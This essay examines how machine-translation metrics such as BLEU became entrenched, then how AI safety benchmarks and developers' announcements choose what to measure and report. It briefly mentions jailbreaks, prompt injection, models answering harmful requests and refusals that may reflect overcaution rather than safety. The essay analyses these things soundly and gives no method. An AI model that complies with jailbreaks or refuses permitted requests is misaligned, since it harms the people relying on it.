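1. Count how many of the machine's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word phrases, also occur in the reference. "The" occurs three times in the machine's version but only twice in the reference, so only two of the three count. This rule, called clipping, stops a system from scoring well by repeating common words. The shares that match are 6/7 for single words, 4/6 for pairs, 3/5 for triples and 2/4 for four-word phrases.
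2. Take the geometric mean of the four shares, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root. The result is 0.64.
3. Apply a brevity penalty, since a system could otherwise output only the few words it was sure of. If the machine's version has *c* words and the reference has *r*, and *c* is smaller than *r*, multiply by e^(1 − *r*/*c*). Here that is e^(1 − 8/7), or 0.87.

The BLEU score is 0.64 × 0.87 = 0.56. Researchers usually multiply it by 100 and speak of 56 points.

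BLEU can score a wrong translation of the same sentence far above a correct one. "The nurse gave the patient a new bed" scores 84 points, although "bed" is wrong. "The nurse administered a new medicine to the patient" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no three-word phrase with the reference. The problem is smaller in practice, because researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score, and they can use several references. But BLEU still penalizes a harmless synonym as much as a wrong noun, much as accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss equally.

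### Why IBM wanted a cheap score

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues described BLEU in a 2001 IBM research report, *Bleu*, and formally published the metric in 2002. They explained their reasons for developing it in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), written with researchers from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Until then, committees had rated translations for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the content came through. The researchers accepted that these ratings were valid, but thought them too expensive for developers who wanted to test a system after every change. Ratings from different committees were also hard to compare, because nobody could say whether a 4 on a five-point scale meant the same as a 6 on a seven-point scale. With BLEU, a laboratory pays for the reference translations once and can then score any number of systems in seconds.

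DARPA, which had graded speech recognition projects on shared tests in the 1980s, paid for part of IBM's work on BLEU. IBM modelled BLEU on the word error rate, which had worked well for speech researchers. The US standards institute NIST made BLEU the official metric of its 2006 translation evaluation, while acknowledging that no single metric covered every aspect of performance. Entrants therefore had a reason to improve their scores even if they thought BLEU was a poor metric.

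In an early test of BLEU, English speakers rated translations from Chinese into English by three programs and two human translators. The correlation between BLEU and their average ratings was 0.99. But a correlation this high is easy to get when the human translators are much better than the programs. Suppose that people rate three programs 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and two humans 4.0 and 4.1, and that a metric gives the same five 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.51. The correlation is 0.99, although the metric ranks the programs in reverse order. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that such outliers had often made researchers too confident in their metrics.

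Papineni and colleagues were more cautious than many later users. They noted that a single number could not track both fluency and adequacy unless the two rose and fell together. They also found that short phrases better predicted adequacy and long phrases better predicted fluency, and suggested counting longer phrases as systems improved. Researchers still kept four words as the standard maximum, presumably because changing it would have made new scores incomparable with old ones.

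### What 769 papers reported

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers that compared translation systems, published at the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020. They found that 98.8% of the papers used BLEU, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human ratings to judge quality. In 2019 and 2020, 82.1% relied on BLEU alone.

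Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, which generally agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences. Only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers. ChrF compares short sequences of characters instead of words, so it gives some credit for a word with the wrong ending. It is at least as easy to calculate as BLEU.

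Marie and colleagues assume that researchers used BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with earlier ones, or found differences in BLEU easier to interpret than differences in an unfamiliar score. Some reviewers also demanded BLEU. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported only a rival metric, METEOR.

The comparisons were often less reliable than researchers thought. A BLEU score depends on how a program splits the text into words and whether it ignores capital letters. When Marie and colleagues processed the same Japanese-to-English translations in six common ways, the score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8, and many papers claimed progress based on smaller differences. SacreBLEU, a tool released in 2018, standardises the calculation, but researchers were slow to adopt it. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier work,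 a practice that had been rare before 2015.

Copying rivals' scores may also have led fewer researchers to test whether differences in scores were statistically significant. The share of papers that ran such a test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. The test requires the rival's translations, which a researcher who copies a score usually doesn't have. The timing fits, but copying can explain only part of the fall, since most papers did not copy scores and could have run the test.

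Researchers who reported BLEU for comparability could also have reported chrF, which would have taken a few minutes. One possible reason they didn't is that a second metric could weaken a paper's claim by disagreeing with the first. In a 2020 competition in Japanese-to-English translation, a system from NiuTrans beat one from Tohoku University by 1.1 BLEU points, but Tohoku's came first in both chrF and human evaluation. A NiuTrans researcher writing a paper about that result would have had little incentive to mention chrF. Reviewers also gave authors little reason to add chrF, and Marie and colleagues report that some asked authors to remove metrics other than BLEU.

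### How often BLEU agreed with people

In the same year, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) tested the metrics against 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems, a much larger collection than earlier studies had used. *To Ship or Not to Ship* measured how often a metric ranked two systems in the same order as human raters did, which would happen half the time by chance.

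| | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs that raters clearly distinguished |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |

COMET, published in 2020, is a learned metric. Its developers took a neural network trained on text in many languages and trained it further on people's ratings of translations, so that it predicts the rating a person would give. It can therefore score "medicine" as a reasonable substitute for "drug". Some of those ratings were for news articles from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which might have given COMET an unfair advantage on similar material. Kocmi and colleagues checked this with languages that WMT's raters had not covered and with parliamentary debates, and COMET still did best or tied for best.

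BLEU scored the worse system higher in 203 of the clearly distinguished pairs. The median BLEU difference in those pairs was 1.3 points, and researchers commonly treated a difference of one or two points as reliable.

Microsoft had used BLEU as its main automatic metric during development, and it asked people to rate a new version only if BLEU had improved. When Kocmi and colleagues compared successive versions of Microsoft's systems, BLEU agreed with the raters 99.4% of the time, slightly more than any other metric. When they compared Microsoft's systems with those of other companies, BLEU agreed with the raters 90.7% of the time and COMET 98.4%. BLEU probably did so well on Microsoft's own systems because developers had already discarded the versions it scored badly, including some that people would have preferred. The researchers call this indirect evidence, since nobody rated the discarded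 versions. They also mention another explanation, that the remaining versions were easy to tell apart with any metric.

Microsoft's developers also used BLEU in internal tests, which do not have to be comparable with anyone else's paper. This suggests that they were not using it only to coordinate with other researchers, and that they probably trusted it or were used to it. They also paid for human ratings before releasing a system, so they trusted BLEU less than many academics did. Other companies may have relied on it less. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024) tracked commercial systems over time and found that their BLEU scores rose less consistently than their scores on other metrics, which is weak evidence that developers did not optimise for BLEU alone.

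The Microsoft researchers advised others to use COMET as the main metric and chrF as a second one, and not to use BLEU. They considered recommending that different groups commit to different learned metrics, which might reveal improvements that a single metric would miss. They decided against it because they feared that researchers would pick whichever metric confirmed their results.

### When switching pays

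Researchers who value comparability may be unwilling to switch to a better metric alone, but they gain by following once enough colleagues have switched. A simple model shows how many are enough. Give the old metric a validity of 0.6 and the new one 0.9. Each researcher also gains the share of colleagues who use the same metric, because their results are comparable with more of the literature. If *s* is the share of colleagues who have switched, a researcher gets

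0.6 + (1 − *s*) from the old metric and 0.9 + *s* from the new one.

Switching pays when 0.9 + *s* > 1.6 − *s*, that is, when *s* > 0.35.

| Share who have switched | Payoff from the old metric | Payoff from the new metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 1.90 |

If a fifth of the field switches for some reason, they would still do better by going back.

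These payoffs are invented, but the model fits two features of the history. First, a slightly better metric has almost no chance of replacing BLEU. If the new metric had a validity of 0.62, switching would benefit a researcher only after 49% of researchers had switched. Kocmi and colleagues found no year from 2015 to 2020 in which BLEU agreed with human judgments better than chrF did, but researchers mostly ignored chrF. It was only about one percentage point better than BLEU in the Microsoft data, while COMET was almost nine points better. Second, the model explains why 108 separate proposals achieved so little, since even researchers who wanted to leave BLEU had no obvious alternative to agree on.

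The organisers of a shared task, a competition in which many groups translate the same texts, can change the metric for all entrants at once, so that nobody has to switch alone. NIST's evaluation led entrants to adopt BLEU in this way. Reviewers can encourage a switch one paper at a time by asking for a better metric, as they once asked for BLEU. Marie and colleagues proposed a four-point checklist for this purpose, with one point for using human ratings or a metric that agrees with them better than BLEU does.

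A large company can switch to a new metric first because it gains less from comparability. If agreement with the whole field is worth only 0.2 to the company, the old metric gives it at most 0.8 and the new one at least 0.9, so it should switch even if nobody else does. The company also loses money when it releases the worse of two systems. But if comparability matters so little to companies, they have less reason to settle on a common metric, and AI developers do vary widely in the benchmarks they publish.

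The model leaves out the option of reporting both metrics. A researcher who reports COMET alongside BLEU can still compare results with the older literature, and makes COMET slightly more useful to everyone else. If authors have some reason to report both, the field can pass 35% without anyone being worse off.

### The move to learned metrics

The change was slow at first. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) surveyed 345 translation papers from four recent years of two leading conferences. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, the same share that Marie and colleagues had found for the previous decade. COMET appeared in 10.4%, and fewer than a quarter used any neural metric. Some of these papers probably predate the Microsoft study, so the survey may understate how quickly researchers responded to it. Still, most researchers who took up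 COMET used it alongside BLEU.

By late 2025, learned metrics had become the usual way to rank systems automatically. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) refers to the "current dominance of COMET" in such rankings. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, uses the past tense when it says that virtually all papers used BLEU as their primary metric. It still includes BLEU among its own main metrics and describes the long record of past scores as valuable. The date of the change is uncertain because these are researchers' descriptions rather than counts of papers.

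WMT did much to bring about the shift away from BLEU. Since 2008 it has run a yearly competition for metrics as well as one for translation systems, and learned metrics repeatedly came out ahead. Its human ratings also gave developers the data to train such metrics. But publishing evidence was not enough, since the yearly results had already favoured chrF over BLEU without much effect. Around 2020, a metric with a large advantage appeared, and Microsoft, a large employer, then made a clear recommendation. Tom Kocmi and Roman Grundkiewicz, who worked on the Microsoft study, later had a say in the shared task as two of the organisers of WMT in 2025.

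Those organisers do not let learned metrics decide the final ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking. Such a system produces many candidate translations and keeps one that a metric scores highly, so the same metric, or a similar one, will tend to overrate the system, an example of Goodhart's law. The official results came from professional annotators, who marked the errors in each translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse than the best systems when people judged it.

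Human ratings cost money, so in 2025 WMT had annotators judge only about half of its 30 language pairs and scored the rest automatically. For a related competition on shrinking language models, it had another language model grade the translations. Other researchers are trying to make human evaluation cheaper or more reliable. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) has people evaluate several translations at once, and *Pearmut* (2026) aims to make human evaluation "trivial" to set up. If human evaluation does become cheaper, the cost argument that favoured BLEU in 2002 will be weaker.

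Progress in translation has also undermined the idea behind BLEU, that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional's. In 2025 the human references were among the top-rated translations for only six of 15 language pairs. For the other nine, a metric that rewards closeness to the reference may penalise a system for improving on it. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics do not reflect this. Learned metrics can avoid the problem by not using a reference. In the Microsoft data, a version of COMET that compared the translation only with the original text picked the raters' winner 83.2% of the time, almost as often as the standard version. But a metric without a reference depends entirely on what its network has learned, and researchers cannot find the cause of its mistakes by checking which phrases matched.

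### Concentration elsewhere in machine learning

BLEU also spread to tasks that IBM had not designed it for. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) reviewed papers on programs that write text, such as summaries and descriptions of data, and found that BLEU was the most popular automatic metric at both conferences it covered. Critics have questioned BLEU's validity for these tasks even more than for translation, because there are many more good ways to summarise an article than to translate a sentence. Comparability is also a weak reason to use BLEU here, because 63.6% of the papers that used it gave no details of how they calculated their scores.

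Dataset use is similarly concentrated, although many datasets are available. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) collected 32,209 results from 3,867 papers, covering 2,298 benchmark datasets, an average of about 14 results per dataset. But Koch, Denton and colleagues, in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), found that researchers in many areas of machine learning increasingly used the same few datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they counted.

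Coordination can explain why researchers use the same few datasets, but not why those datasets come from so few institutions. Perhaps the twelve institutions made better datasets, or had the money to make larger ones. Their reputation probably helped too. A researcher who wants comparable results has to guess which dataset others will use, and a famous laboratory's dataset is a safe guess even if a less famous group has made a better one. The institutions then gain influence over what the field measures, and a reason to keep their datasets in use.

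## What the builders of safety benchmarks choose to measure

Like IBM's researchers working on translation, researchers who build a safety benchmark need a number that other people can easily calculate and will want to report, even though experts disagree on how to define the property it measures. They have to decide which harms to cover, how to test for them and what counts as a failure. They tend to make similar choices, even for harms as different as racial bias and advice on making weapons.

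### What 210 benchmarks have in common

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched preprints and papers from the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for "benchmark" together with words such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults). They coded the benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped showing new patterns, after about 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

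| Design choice | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 (89%) |
| Cover only risks that the builders defined in advance | 170 (81%) |
| Reduce safety mainly to a share of passes or failures | 166 (79%) |
| Test one question and one answer at a time | 143 (68%) |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 (34%) |
| Separate levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 (7%) |

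The stopping rule comes from interview research. It helps to show when a list of design types is complete, but it doesn't make the sample representative, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. Still, most of the gaps in the table are so large that changing a few coding decisions wouldn't remove them.

Of the 40 benchmarks that go beyond predefined risks, 33 look for new examples of a harm that people already expect. Some of these use programs that repeatedly rewrite jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Another five test for problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning, such as models performing worse on unfamiliar data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody predicted, which is understandable because nobody can write a test question about a harm they haven't thought of. The figure of 33 is more surprising,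 because methods for generating new attacks automatically already exist.

A pass rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the model helped a poisoner or wrote a rude joke. It also doesn't show why a model passed. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the linguist Brett Reynolds points out that a model that doesn't answer a harmful request may be safe, too cautious, incapable of answering or confused about what the user wanted. Reynolds built a small test that scores these possibilities separately, but the finer labels were hard to automate. A language model that graded the 54 answers in his pilot agreed with him on none of the answers he had marked as risky, though he was the only person who had labelled them.

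### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of harmful request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

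| | Refusal rate | Such requests per 100,000 | Harmful answers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 790 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5,930 | 1,150 |

(In the paper's main table, the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content have changed places. The figures here follow its appendix, where the formula works.)

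Haiku refuses most requests of every kind, but by this estimate it would give harmful sexual answers about a thousand times as often as harmful answers about self-harm. Yu and colleagues want a figure that changes with the mix of requests because they are estimating harm in use, whereas Yule wanted a coefficient that stayed the same when a hospital treated more of its patients.

They say that the weighting leaves the ranking of models unchanged, which is true within one category because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. The ranking can change if a developer adds up the categories. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused more often than the smaller Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) on self-harm, hate and violence, but less often on sexual content. Opus does better on a simple average of the four refusal rates, at 85% against 83%, but Llama does better on the weighted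 figures, with about 1,370 harmful answers per 100,000 requests against about 2,000 for Opus.

The weighted ranking may not be the better one. The formula applies the refusal rate on test prompts to real requests, although ordinary sexual requests may be much milder than the ones in a benchmark. It also leaves out severity. A developer who relied on it would work on sexual content first, even though one answer that encourages a suicide could do more harm than hundreds of explicit stories.

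Yu and colleagues add severity in a second example, about copyright. They estimate what a platform with 1,000 daily users might pay each year because people trick a model into reproducing protected text:

1. Users make about 3.65 million requests a year, and about 1% of them are jailbreaks.
2. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, fails on 0.6% of copyright jailbreaks.
3. About 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, judging by the ratio of American copyright suits to takedown notices.
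4. A typical award is about $31,600.

Multiplying these gives about $14,000. The calculation treats all jailbreaks as attempts to get copyrighted text, which raises the estimate. It also uses the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale rather than their average, which lowers the estimate because a few awards run into millions. Yu and colleagues offer the figure only as an order of magnitude. Still, it shows that a benchmark builder would need a lot of information to turn a failure rate into a cost, most of it about courts and users rather than the model.

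Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. For scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the researchers put ChatGPT's share of teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%, which accounts for most of the difference in harm. A health ministry might well want the estimate of potential harm, because it shows where better replies would help the most teenagers, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the failure rate.

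### What benchmark developers told interviewers

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Four worked in industry at the time and one at a university. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and social media, so the interviews show how some developers think but can't be used to estimate how common each view is.

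The developers hoped that their benchmarks would measure progress, allow comparisons and hold companies to account, but they often did not know whether anyone used them. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether other developers had adopted it. He had meant to improve it over time but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset because he expected new models to learn from any prompt he published.

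Benchmark developers differed on how to treat disagreement among the people who label a benchmark's answers. One developer treated low agreement as a defect. He had worked with mental health experts who struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and he held training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer to agreement. Another wanted benchmarks to record the whole range of labellers' views, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes.

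Both can be right, depending on why people disagree. If two psychiatrists differ because one misread the transcript, training improves the labels, but if they weigh a patient's freedom against safety differently, training only hides the value judgment, much as a reported accuracy hides the choice of *w*. A builder who sees only the agreement score can't tell which case applies. A benchmark with one correct label per answer is also far easier to score, so builders have a practical reason to treat all disagreement as error.

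The participants from industry said that their companies needed safety evaluations because they based important decisions on them. Instead of published benchmarks, they relied on red teaming, user logs and complaints, and they kept changing their tests as new problems appeared. Microsoft's translation developers used BLEU in private too, but if these participants are typical, AI companies rely much less on published safety benchmarks when no outsider will see the result.

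### Designing a benchmark that others will adopt

Builders can improve a benchmark's chances of adoption, and some advice tells them how. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which its director Dan Hendrycks drafted with Thomas Woodside in 2022, recommends the following:

- Use a metric that is already standard in the field.
- Combine the results into as few numbers as possible, ideally one.
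- Do not rely on people to score the answers.
- Avoid updates, so that scores stay comparable over time.
- Make the tasks hard enough that current models score badly, because researchers lose interest in a problem that looks nearly solved.

Much of this conflicts with the advice of Yu and colleagues, who want builders to report different harms separately, ask affected communities what counts as harm and keep revising the test. The two sets of advice have different aims. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that researchers may ignore a benchmark altogether if it fails on even one point, such as ease of use, and that a valid benchmark improves nothing if nobody uses it. They also care about validity, and suggest drawing test items from many different sources to make a high score harder to fake. But several of their rules are meant to help researchers coordinate, so they would apply equally well to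 a bad benchmark. A builder who follows them gets a metric that, like BLEU, makes results easy to compare but tends to stay in use too long.

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces this way of working to the 1960s, when W. H. Highleyman of Bell Labs and a colleague collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman posted them for the cost of reproduction and shipping. He warned that the data were incomplete and only a temporary standard. But sharing them had a scientific benefit. One published method that had recognised 78.4% of the characters in its inventors' own tests recognised only 19.6% of Highleyman's.

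Shared tests later served people outside the laboratory too. Orr and Kang argue that DARPA's evaluations let funders check progress without relying on the researchers' word. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix held a public contest, offering a million dollars to the first team to improve its film recommendations by 10%, measured by accuracy on old ratings. The winners combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used their solution, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and because it had begun streaming films and could now see what people watched instead of asking them for ratings.

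Safety benchmarks also serve funders and the public, who usually can't judge a model for themselves. MLCommons, a consortium best known for its speed tests of AI hardware, released a safety benchmark for them called AILuminate in December 2024. The working group behind it included staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, as well as academics and people from civil society, and a paper on an earlier version had about a hundred authors. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard. It measures how often a chat model gives answers that break its rules, and converts the result into one of five grades:

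| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Poor | More than 3 times |

The reference system consists of openly available models, so four of the five grades depend on what other models achieve. Competing companies can agree on such a scale without saying how much harm is acceptable. But a grade means little without the reference. A model that breaks the rules in 2.5% of its answers is Good if the reference system does so in 2%, and Poor if the reference system does so in 0.5%. The companies in the working group build or sell AI systems and would benefit from lenient grades, but each also has a reason to oppose a scale that favors its rivals.

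### Safety scores that mostly track capability

A model might score well on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that differed most from model to model, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
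3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
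| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could raise its scores on those safety benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

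The figure of one half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included GPQA because researchers use it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. But GPQA tests scientific knowledge, so its correlation with capability is unsurprising. The sample was also small. With 26 models, the correlation of 0.33 for Discrim-Eval is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.65, so a benchmark that looks independent of capability may actually correlate with it.

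The choice of metric can change what a benchmark measures, even when the test questions stay the same. Suppose one model says it is 50% sure of every answer and gets 50% right, while another says it is 90% sure and gets 90% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy, and both get a perfect 0 on RMS calibration error. But the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, because it also penalises being unsure. Ren and colleagues found that, on one language test, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the RMS error only 0.20. Researchers can reasonably use the Brier score to compare two ways of calibrating one model, but differences between models mostly reflect how much each one knows.

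One objection is that safety may really improve with capability. A model that knows more medicine will recommend fewer dangerous doses, so scores on a valid test of dosing advice should correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, noting that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. In a summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they advise safety researchers to focus on problems "that aren't solved with scale" rather than those that shrink as models grow.

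This advice is sensible for researchers choosing a project, but it doesn't show that a benchmark lacks construct validity. A hospital that wants to know whether a model gives safe doses needs the dosing test, even if scores on it closely track general capability. The results for weapons knowledge also show that Ren and colleagues are more concerned with incentives than with how much a benchmark reveals beyond capability. WMDP's correlation with capability is −0.88, so capability predicts how models rank on it about as well as if the correlation were 0.88. Yet Ren and colleagues do not count WMDP as prone to safetywashing, because a company can't improve its score by making a model more capable.

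*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) later compared up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and says whether each was unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when R-Judge was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records. The correlation was 0.16 when the score counted only how many safe records a model recognised as safe. This second correlation had been 0.85 in a test of only nine models, which is a reason for caution about any correlation from a small group.

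R-Judge's official metric, the F1 score, has the more basic fault of giving no direct credit for recognising safe records. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Weak models can also look safe. Llama 3.1 8B was among the weakest in general knowledge of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, but it ranked safest on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It ranked last at recognising safe records in R-Judge and second to last at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working with. AgentHarm's score doesn't account for whether the agent refused, so the model may have done well partly because it could not finish the tasks. Still, AgentHarm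 seems to measure more than capability. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, its scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with those on a separate jailbreak test, which would be expected if both measure willingness to help with harmful requests. The three benchmarks ranked the 18 models differently, so a company could not safely substitute one for another.

### Why builders make similar choices

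Ease of scoring explains much of what benchmark builders choose to measure. A program can grade thousands of single answers overnight, whereas a long conversation needs a person or another model to play the user. Grading severity requires a theory of harm, and the developer who worked with mental health experts found it hard even to get everyone into the same meeting. But difficulty doesn't explain some of the simplest omissions. AIR 2024 scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for ambiguous replies, and then reports the share of answers that scored 1. Reporting the average would have taken no extra work. Yu and colleagues found that builders also typically leave out confidence intervals, which take seconds to calculate.

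Habit explains these cases better. Capability researchers have long reported the share of correct answers, and people who build safety benchmarks often publish at the same conferences. R-Judge's builders used F1, a standard metric for classifiers, on data where a model can score well by always giving the same answer. But *Devising ML Metrics* recommends imitation as a strategy, which complicates this explanation. Builders who follow this advice may copy an old metric because they expect others to recognise it, not because they think it suits safety.

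The rewards of publishing may explain why builders seldom maintain their benchmarks. A researcher gets credit for the paper that introduces a benchmark, and probably much less for correcting it later. The Center for AI Safety points out that a fixed benchmark keeps scores comparable, but the developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed said they didn't update theirs because of the cost, the difficulty of getting new data and the lack of any incentive. There were only four of these developers, and they may have left out less flattering reasons.

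The evidence on sponsors' interests is the weakest. One of the developers thought that companies build and promote safety benchmarks partly for public relations. Ren and colleagues make the same charge and add that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants, but they offer no data on how often either happens. Yu and colleagues did not record who paid for the benchmarks they reviewed. A comparison of industry-funded and independent benchmarks would help, especially if it showed whether sponsors' models do better on the tests they funded. Academics with no model to sell also build pass-or-fail tests from fixed prompts, so commercial interests are unlikely to be the main reason for that design. Those interests could matter more when a company decides which scores to publish.

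## Which results AI developers publish

A company that releases an AI model usually publishes an announcement, such as a blog post, and often a longer technical document called a model card or system card. Its staff have normally run more tests than either document mentions, and the company can decide whether to include most of the results. Because AI companies compete for customers, they have a stronger commercial reason than academic benchmark builders to choose carefully.

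### What the announcements highlight

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Chinese companies. The announcements for 112 of the models cited at least one benchmark, and together they cited 231. The researchers left out model cards because they wanted to know what companies tell the general public.

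Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% were reported for only one model. The most popular, AIME 2025, uses problems from a mathematics contest for American high-school students. It appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, while the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%.

Comparing models is somewhat easier than these percentages make it look. The 63.2% figure gives a benchmark cited once by one company the same weight as AIME 2025, and some of the 139 models produce images, audio or video and so need different tests. Two chat models may well have published results on several of the same popular benchmarks. But a customer who cares about something other than mathematics, coding and general knowledge will often find no benchmark on which two developers have both published results.

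Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write code, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes used it as evidence of "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence" between releases. Writing code requires reasoning, so the "reasoning" label is defensible. Still, a company that can relabel a test after seeing the score can use a good result to support the claim it wants to make about the new model.

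Baack and colleagues see a trend towards companies building the benchmarks as well. Across all benchmarks in the sample, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks from 2025 alone, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. In 36 cases a developer cited a benchmark that it had built or helped to build, and OpenAI cited ten of its own. However, the announcements all come from one year, so the sample includes only the older benchmarks that companies still cite, which may differ from those they have dropped. The researchers also date SWE-bench Verified, a prominent coding benchmark, to 2025, although OpenAI released it in August 2024.

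None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias, harmful behaviour or security problems such as prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Some companies do publish figures on these elsewhere.

### Safety results in longer documents

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, includes two tables showing which benchmark results each developer reported for seven well-known models. One table lists nine capability benchmarks, and the other lists nine for "responsible AI", which covers safety, fairness and factual accuracy.

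| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
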